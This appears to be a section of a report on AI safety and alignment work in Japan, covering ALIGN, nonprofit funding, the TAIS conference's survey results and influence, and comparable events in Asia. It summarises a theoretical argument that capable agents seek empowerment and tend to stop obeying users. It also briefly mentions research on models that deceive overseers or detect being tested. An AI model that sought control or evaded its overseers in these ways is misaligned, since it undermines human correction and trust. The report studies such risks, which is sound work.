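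### The AI Alignment Network

ALIGN is the main Japanese organisation devoted to alignment. Koichi Takahashi, who works on AI for science at RIKEN and Keio University, chairs it, and Kanai is a co-founder. Its founding date is unclear. In a talk dated 30 June 2024, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) gave it as September 2024, although ALIGN already had about 100 active members. September 2024 may have been the planned date of its formal establishment, or a mistake for September 2023. An undated comment by Shoka Kadoi describes a symposium to celebrate ALIGN's establishment, which may be the event Takahashi announced for 9 September 2024.

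Takahashi argued that Japan had discussed immediate problems such as bias and copyright at length but paid little attention to long-term risks. In response, ALIGN ran study groups, webinars with foreign researchers, and what Takahashi called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Its online community had more than 290 members by June 2025.

ALIGN takes a broad view of alignment. Takahashi distinguishes three tasks: the narrow one of making today's models do what developers and users want, controlling more capable future systems, and building a society in which people and many AIs get along. ALIGN's research therefore ranges from the mathematics of neural networks to whether a society of humans and superintelligent machines could be stable.

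One example is a paper by Yusuke Hayashi, an ALIGN director, and Takahashi, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. It starts from a measure of intelligence devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent's strategy and μ is an environment, meaning any world that a computer program could generate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all such environments, and simpler ones count for more. The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. No one can build it, because the calculation would never finish, but theorists can study Self-AIXI, a learning agent whose strategy approaches AIXI's.

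The other ingredient is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it next. A prisoner in a locked cell has little empowerment, and one with the keys has much more. Hayashi (2025), in *AIアライメントの新たな地平*, argued in three steps:

1. What Self-AIXI maximises includes empowerment.
2. An agent that doesn't maximise empowerment can't reach AIXI's level, so developers who want general intelligence must make their agents more autonomous.
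3. More autonomous agents tend to stop following their users' instructions.

Alignment researchers often argue that a capable AI would seek power as a means to some other goal. Hayashi argues that the drive for control is part of what makes the agent capable, which would make it harder to remove. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because an agent can have many options without using them against its users, and Hayashi presents disobedience only as a tendency. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power is also very different from a real product. Still, this is alignment research in the strict sense, and Hayashi presented it to AI Safety Tokyo.

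On 1 January 2026, ALIGN opened an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, chaired by Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Yamakawa believes that humanity is losing the ability to control AI as a tool and should prepare to live alongside it, each protecting the other's well-being. *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026) says the chapter welcomes research on "AI immune systems" and on how machines might develop ethics of their own. Its council includes philosophers and neuroscientists as well as AI researchers. Conjecture noticed the same outlook at the 2023 conference, and Kadoi, a participant in ALIGN's discussions, also links it to Japan's animist and polytheistic traditions. The approach would be of little use against an AI that had no interest in coexistence, so its value depends heavily on whether the research on machine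 ethics succeeds.

Money is short throughout the nonprofit sector. In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Esa Koskinen wrote in 2026 that volunteers run most of the groups and that people close to him had made 20 to 25 grant applications that year, of which only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. About a dozen people he knew had come to Japan, done independent safety research for six months, then left the field for lack of funding. Koskinen directs AI Safety Tokyo and was appealing for donations, so he had an interest in his estimate that the sector needs another $2.1 million. He also points out that J-AISI gives no grants and that other public research money is designed for companies and consortia, which would explain why so little of it reaches nonprofits.

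### How much of this work is about alignment?

None of the 20 projects on the J-AISI partners' list or the ten benchmark subgroups has "alignment" in its title. Most deal with misuse, reliability, false information, bias or privacy. The company groups also cover standards and legal responsibility. In the benchmark project's security presentation, Otsuka (2026) lists alignment as one of several items under safety, alongside hallucination and ethics.

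How much of this work counts as alignment depends partly on the definition. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is alignment in Takahashi's narrow sense, and by that definition NII does a good deal of alignment work. Research on whether a very capable system would pursue its own goals is much rarer. It is concentrated in ALIGN and a few small groups, though AIST's new agenda overlaps with it somewhat.

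NII has a research centre and a budget, while much of the nonprofit work depends on people's spare time. The two sides are closer in membership. ALIGN's online community had more than 290 members in 2025, and NII's safety group had 342 a year later. These figures make them look more equal than they are, because joining a discussion channel takes little effort.

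## How much influence has the conference had, and how does it compare with other events?

TAIS has probably helped some people find research partners, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a decision by the Japanese government. Most of the evidence of its effects comes from a survey the organisers ran after the first edition, in April 2024.

### The 2024 survey

The organisers received 68 responses from people who had attended in person. They reported a response rate of 58%, but 68 is 65% of the 105 attendees they counted. A rate of 58% would mean about 117 people were counted, so the organisers may have included some who registered but did not attend.

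The survey responses were very positive, and every respondent reported learning something new. About 45% of respondents, or 31 people, said they had met a new research collaborator. Even if nobody who skipped the survey met one, that is 29% of attendees, a good result for two days of lectures. The organisers had hoped for more. Collaborations planned at conferences often don't happen, and the organisers wrote that it was too early to tell whether these would lead to research that mattered.

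Answering the survey was also voluntary, and people who enjoyed a conference are more likely to respond. The survey therefore shows that a fair number of people had a good experience, but not how typical they were. It can't show what they would have done without TAIS, since some of them might have met anyway.

The organisers accounted for missing responses when they reported speakers' satisfaction. Of the 19 speakers, 15 answered, and 13 of those thought TAIS had been worth both the effort and the time it took from other work. The organisers counted the four who didn't answer as dissatisfied and concluded that "at least 70%" of speakers were satisfied. The correct figure is 68%, but the method is sound, and they could have used it for their other results too.

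The 26 respondents who were new to AI safety found the talks no harder to follow than experienced people did, and were about as likely to meet a collaborator. Researchers with a high h-index, a measure of how much others cite their work, were much less likely to meet a collaborator, which may be because they already had plenty.

The results are weaker on the organisers' first goal, which concerned Japanese newcomers. Only 20% of attendees, or about 14 of the respondents, were native Japanese speakers, so even if all of them were new to the field, they were a small part of the audience. Most attendees lived in Japan but weren't Japanese nationals. The organisers said they had "certainly" met this goal, which is generous unless "Japanese researchers" includes foreigners working in Japan.

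They suggested two reasons for the low number: Japanese speakers may have avoided a conference in English, or may be less interested in AI safety than Western migrants are. Attendance at other events is some evidence against the second explanation. A week before TAIS 2024, the University of Tokyo held a public event on AI safety and governance that drew 178 people online and about 30 in person, according to Tokyo College's *International Trends in AI Safety and Governance* (2024). In May 2026, just under 500 people attended J-AISI's event on its benchmark project, in person or online, 日本時事新聞 reported. These events covered safety more broadly than TAIS did, and joining online is easier than spending two days at a conference. Still, some kinds of AI safety clearly have an audience in Japan, and TAIS mostly didn't reach it.

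### Papers, jobs and collaborations

The organisers don't appear to have published a follow-up survey or named a paper, job or joint project that began at TAIS. In the *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* (2024), they appealed to people who wanted to help with "building safety research capacity in Japan". They published no proceedings for the Tokyo editions, so outsiders can't easily check how much capacity the events built. Some collaborations may well have begun there without anyone crediting the conference.

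One independent record of TAIS is NII's award notice, *The research team of JSPS International Research Fellow SPIES Alex* (2024), which announces that Alex Spies's team won the prize for the best poster in 2024. Spies was at Imperial College London, and one of his co-authors, Katsumi Inoue, was a professor at NII. TAIS was meant to encourage this kind of partnership between Japan and the West, but the team had formed and done the work before the conference. The notice does show that a national research institute thought the prize was worth announcing.

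Rogers has made stronger claims about careers, but for the study group rather than the conference. On its funding page, AI Safety Tokyo says it won over at least four mid-career professionals and academics in its first year. One was working closely with ALIGN, and another was starting an organisation to spread good safety practices among companies. The other two were still only looking, one into a move to safety research and one for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI companies. All four cases came before the first TAIS, so the conference can't have caused these changes.

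In his 2025 update on the same page, Rogers wrote that many regular members wanted careers in safety and lacked only good opportunities in Japan. If so, TAIS could succeed in interesting people in alignment research and still lead to very few jobs, because it can't create posts at Japanese universities.

There is better evidence that TAIS gave its hosts a reputation abroad, which was another of their goals. Before the 2024 edition, Austin Chen, a funder on Manifund, wrote that he was backing AI Safety Tokyo partly because of the conference. Dan Hendrycks and Ryan Kidd, who both helped distribute Manifund's money for AI safety, were going, and Chen took this as a strong signal. So the invitations had already helped the group's standing among Western funders, although Rogers said in 2025 that one large funder, Open Philanthropy, had never given it money.

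The smaller 2023 conference has had more known results than TAIS. Besides the Slack channel and ALIGN, it led some participants to start translating alignment texts into Japanese, according to the *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. Being first probably helped, because by 2024 anyone in Japan who wanted to join an alignment group could already find one.

### Contact with the government

In the 2025 update, Rogers wrote that the two Tokyo editions had connected researchers in Japan who were new to AI safety with established ones in the West. The Japanese organisations he listed included J-AISI, NII, RIKEN and the University of Tokyo. He also wrote that members of AI Safety Tokyo had attended several events with J-AISI, which put the group "in contact with key decision makers and regulators". J-AISI isn't a regulator, so "regulators" is an exaggeration. The rest is plausible, but Rogers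 gave no names, dates or numbers, and the page was meant to attract funding.

Other sources confirm that the two circles overlap. On 30 June 2024, less than three months after the first TAIS, a group of academics held an open forum on AI governance in Yokohama. OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024) lists TAIS's main funder, Noeon Research, and J-AISI's parent body, the IPA, as supporters, which can mean anything from giving money to lending a logo. ALIGN was a sponsor, and its chair, Takahashi, gave a talk whose summary dates ALIGN's founding to 2023. Murakami spoke for J-AISI.

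A J-AISI expert, Hiromu Kitamura, also sat on a panel in Tokyo with Kenny Song of Citadel AI and Hiroaki Hamada of Araya. The coding school Le Wagon Tokyo hosted it, and its registration page, *AI Safety*, shows 109 attendees. Song appears in AI Safety Tokyo's list of members and guests. But Citadel AI already works with J-AISI on its evaluation tool, so the two organisations didn't need TAIS to bring them together.

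J-AISI itself does not mention TAIS in its status report for the year to March 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute names plenty of other events there, including an AI safety event beside the India summit, a red-teaming challenge in Singapore, and talks to Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. This might suggest that TAIS didn't matter to the institute, but the omission is weak evidence for several reasons:

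- The report covers what J-AISI did, and it would have no reason to mention a staff member who sat in the audience on a Saturday.
- Only the 2025 edition fell within the year. The Technical AI Safety Conference's programme for that day lists no government speaker.
- J-AISI introduces its list of talks in Japan with "including", so the list isn't complete.
- The institute publicises few of its dealings with outsiders. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, its page of international activities, has only eight entries from November 2024 to May 2026, and two of those are about the same forum.

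It would be more telling if J-AISI had co-hosted TAIS or sent a speaker and then left it out.

Contact also does not by itself show influence. That would take a specific decision, such as to publish a new guide or start a research project, and a reason to think it would have been different without TAIS. For example, an official might credit a talk, or J-AISI might start a project with a researcher it had met there. No such evidence appears to be public.

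J-AISI's work can also be traced more easily to the Hiroshima process and to its exchanges with foreign institutes and Japanese companies than to TAIS. The binding rules that the government began drafting in 2026 target cyberattacks and weapons, which were not specialities of the Tokyo conferences.

Even where Japanese officials have taken up alignment researchers' concerns, they could have heard them somewhere other than TAIS. At the Yokohama forum, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists and much more famous than anyone who spoke at TAIS, talked online about losing control of a rogue AI and the need for treaties. On the same programme, Murakami argued that hard regulation was unsuitable for something that changes so fast.

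### Other events

These events have quite different purposes, but they all bring together people who work on AI safety, and all took place in Asia or had a Japanese host.

| Event | Host | Size | Who could attend | Language | Government presence | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIS, Tokyo, 2024 and 2025 | AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research | 105 in person in 2024; 120 seats in 2025 | Anyone who registered | English | J-AISI among those the organisers say they connected | Recordings of the 2024 talks |
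| Open forum, Yokohama, June 2024 | Academics, at a large AI congress | No figure | Anyone who registered | English, with AI translation planned | Speakers from J-AISI and the communications ministry | Summaries of talks |
| Singapore Alignment Workshop, April 2025 | FAR.AI | Over 150 | People the host selects | Presumably English | Speakers from the British institute | Recordings and a written account |
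| Hiroshima Global Forum, January 2026 | J-AISI and the Cabinet Office | No figure | Day one by registration; day two closed | Japanese and English, interpreted | Government-run | No joint document apparent |
| US–Japan workshop, Washington, January 2026 | NICT | About 50 | Not stated | Presumably English | Run by a national research institute | Written account |
| Scientific exchange, Singapore, May 2026 | Singapore | Over 100 contributors; no attendance figure | Not stated | Presumably English | Government-run; several national institutes contributed | The 2026 Singapore Consensus |
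| Japan–Korea workshop, October 2026 | The two national institutes | 30 | Institute staff | Not stated | Institute staff only | A notice; no signed agreement |

The first TAIS had about twice as many people as NICT's workshop and more than three times as many as the Japanese and Korean institutes' meeting. It had about two-thirds as many as FAR.AI's workshop.

The Hiroshima forum shows how different the government's own events are from TAIS. Attendance was free, as at TAIS, according to the event notice, Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ* (2025). The first day covered Japan's AI policy, the Hiroshima process and companies' safety work, and included presentations by safety institutes. No session in the outline was about alignment. One speaker, Yuko Harayama, heads the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international expert body. GPAI Tokyo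 Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes her talk on how three such centres support responsible AI projects. The second day was a closed meeting for officials and others directly involved.

NICT's workshop a week later dealt mainly with security. It had eight talks and 12 posters (NICT, 2026), with speakers from Google, Cisco, American universities and the research arm of the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. Several talks were about using AI to defend computer networks, which is a different problem from making AI itself behave safely.

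The Japanese and Korean institutes met for technical discussions on 8 and 9 October 2026. 日本時事新聞, summarising J-AISI's announcement, reported that the Japanese side presented its benchmark project and the Korean side presented red teaming for multimodal systems. They also discussed testing models across languages and cultures, a practical problem for both countries. The institutes announced no joint plan. Such a meeting can influence official practice more directly than a public conference can, because the people who build the two governments' tests compare methods there.

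Singapore is the strongest competitor to Tokyo as a meeting place. FAR.AI held its workshop there on 23 April 2025, the day before ICLR, a major machine learning conference that had already drawn many researchers to the city. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), the workshop had more than 40 presentations, half of them five-minute talks, on the same kinds of subjects as TAIS, such as models that deceive their overseers. Gleave, FAR.AI's head, had led his workshop at TAIS 11 days earlier, and Tokyo may have benefited from his already being due in the region.

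Three days after FAR.AI's workshop, researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Contributors to the document included people from OpenAI, the British institute, Tsinghua University and the Oxford institute that became a partner of TAIS a year later. Kitamura of J-AISI also contributed, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Hiromu KITAMURA* (2025).

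The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, just after TAIS in Oxford. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the British, Korean and Japanese institutes. The priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The document also has a guide to funding and policy choices, and a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents.

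TAIS has never produced anything like the Singapore meeting's consensus document, which officials can use even if they missed the meeting. An official who missed TAIS would have to watch the talks. The document gives governments something specific to adopt or reject, but it isn't proof of influence, and much of it recommends research that many of its contributors would have wanted anyway.

Gleave, Hendrycks and Fazl Barez, who have all spoken at TAIS, are among the contributors to the 2026 document. They were already well connected, so their involvement owes little to TAIS. The only contributor listed with a Japanese organisation is Yuma Kurihara of J-AISI. Japan therefore has a small presence at the region's main scientific meeting on AI safety, as it does at TAIS, which has left Tokyo.

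### The case for a small open meeting

The best argument for TAIS is that it admitted people whom the other events would have excluded or offered little. Someone in Tokyo who is curious about alignment can't attend a workshop for the staff of two institutes and needs FAR.AI to select them for its workshop, but they could attend TAIS just by registering. Attracting the 26 newcomers in the survey was an achievement.

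A meeting without official hosts can also cover subjects that no ministry needs. J-AISI has little reason to hold a session on artificial life or the theory of goal-directed machines. Most such research may lead nowhere, but people need to discuss it to find out whether it does.

The conference's small size also helped. Some attendees wrote that the conversations had been more useful than the lectures. When asked what they wanted more of the next year, 60% of respondents chose structured networking, 40% unstructured networking and 30% lectures. The organisers seem to have acted on this feedback, as the 2025 edition had two long workshops and an evening social in place of 18 talks.

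An open conference like TAIS is less useful to officials, who usually need tests they can run or positions they can agree on with other governments. It also depends on people being willing to organise it again. Singapore's government could call a second scientific exchange a year after the first, while AI Safety Tokyo had to look for sponsors and volunteers each time.

The language barrier was a more avoidable limit. TAIS 2024 had no interpretation because of the cost, but the Yokohama forum less than three months later planned to use AI translation, with support from a translation company. Machine translation would have been worse than a human interpreter, but it might have attracted more of the Japanese researchers the conference was for.

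Tokyo's distance from Europe and America made it harder for the organisers to create the "Schelling conference" they hoped for. Most respondents said they would come again, but some said it depended on the location, funding or jet lag. For researchers based in Europe or America, a free conference ticket saves very little compared with the cost of travelling to Tokyo. Singapore had an advantage in 2025 because many of these researchers were already going there for ICLR.
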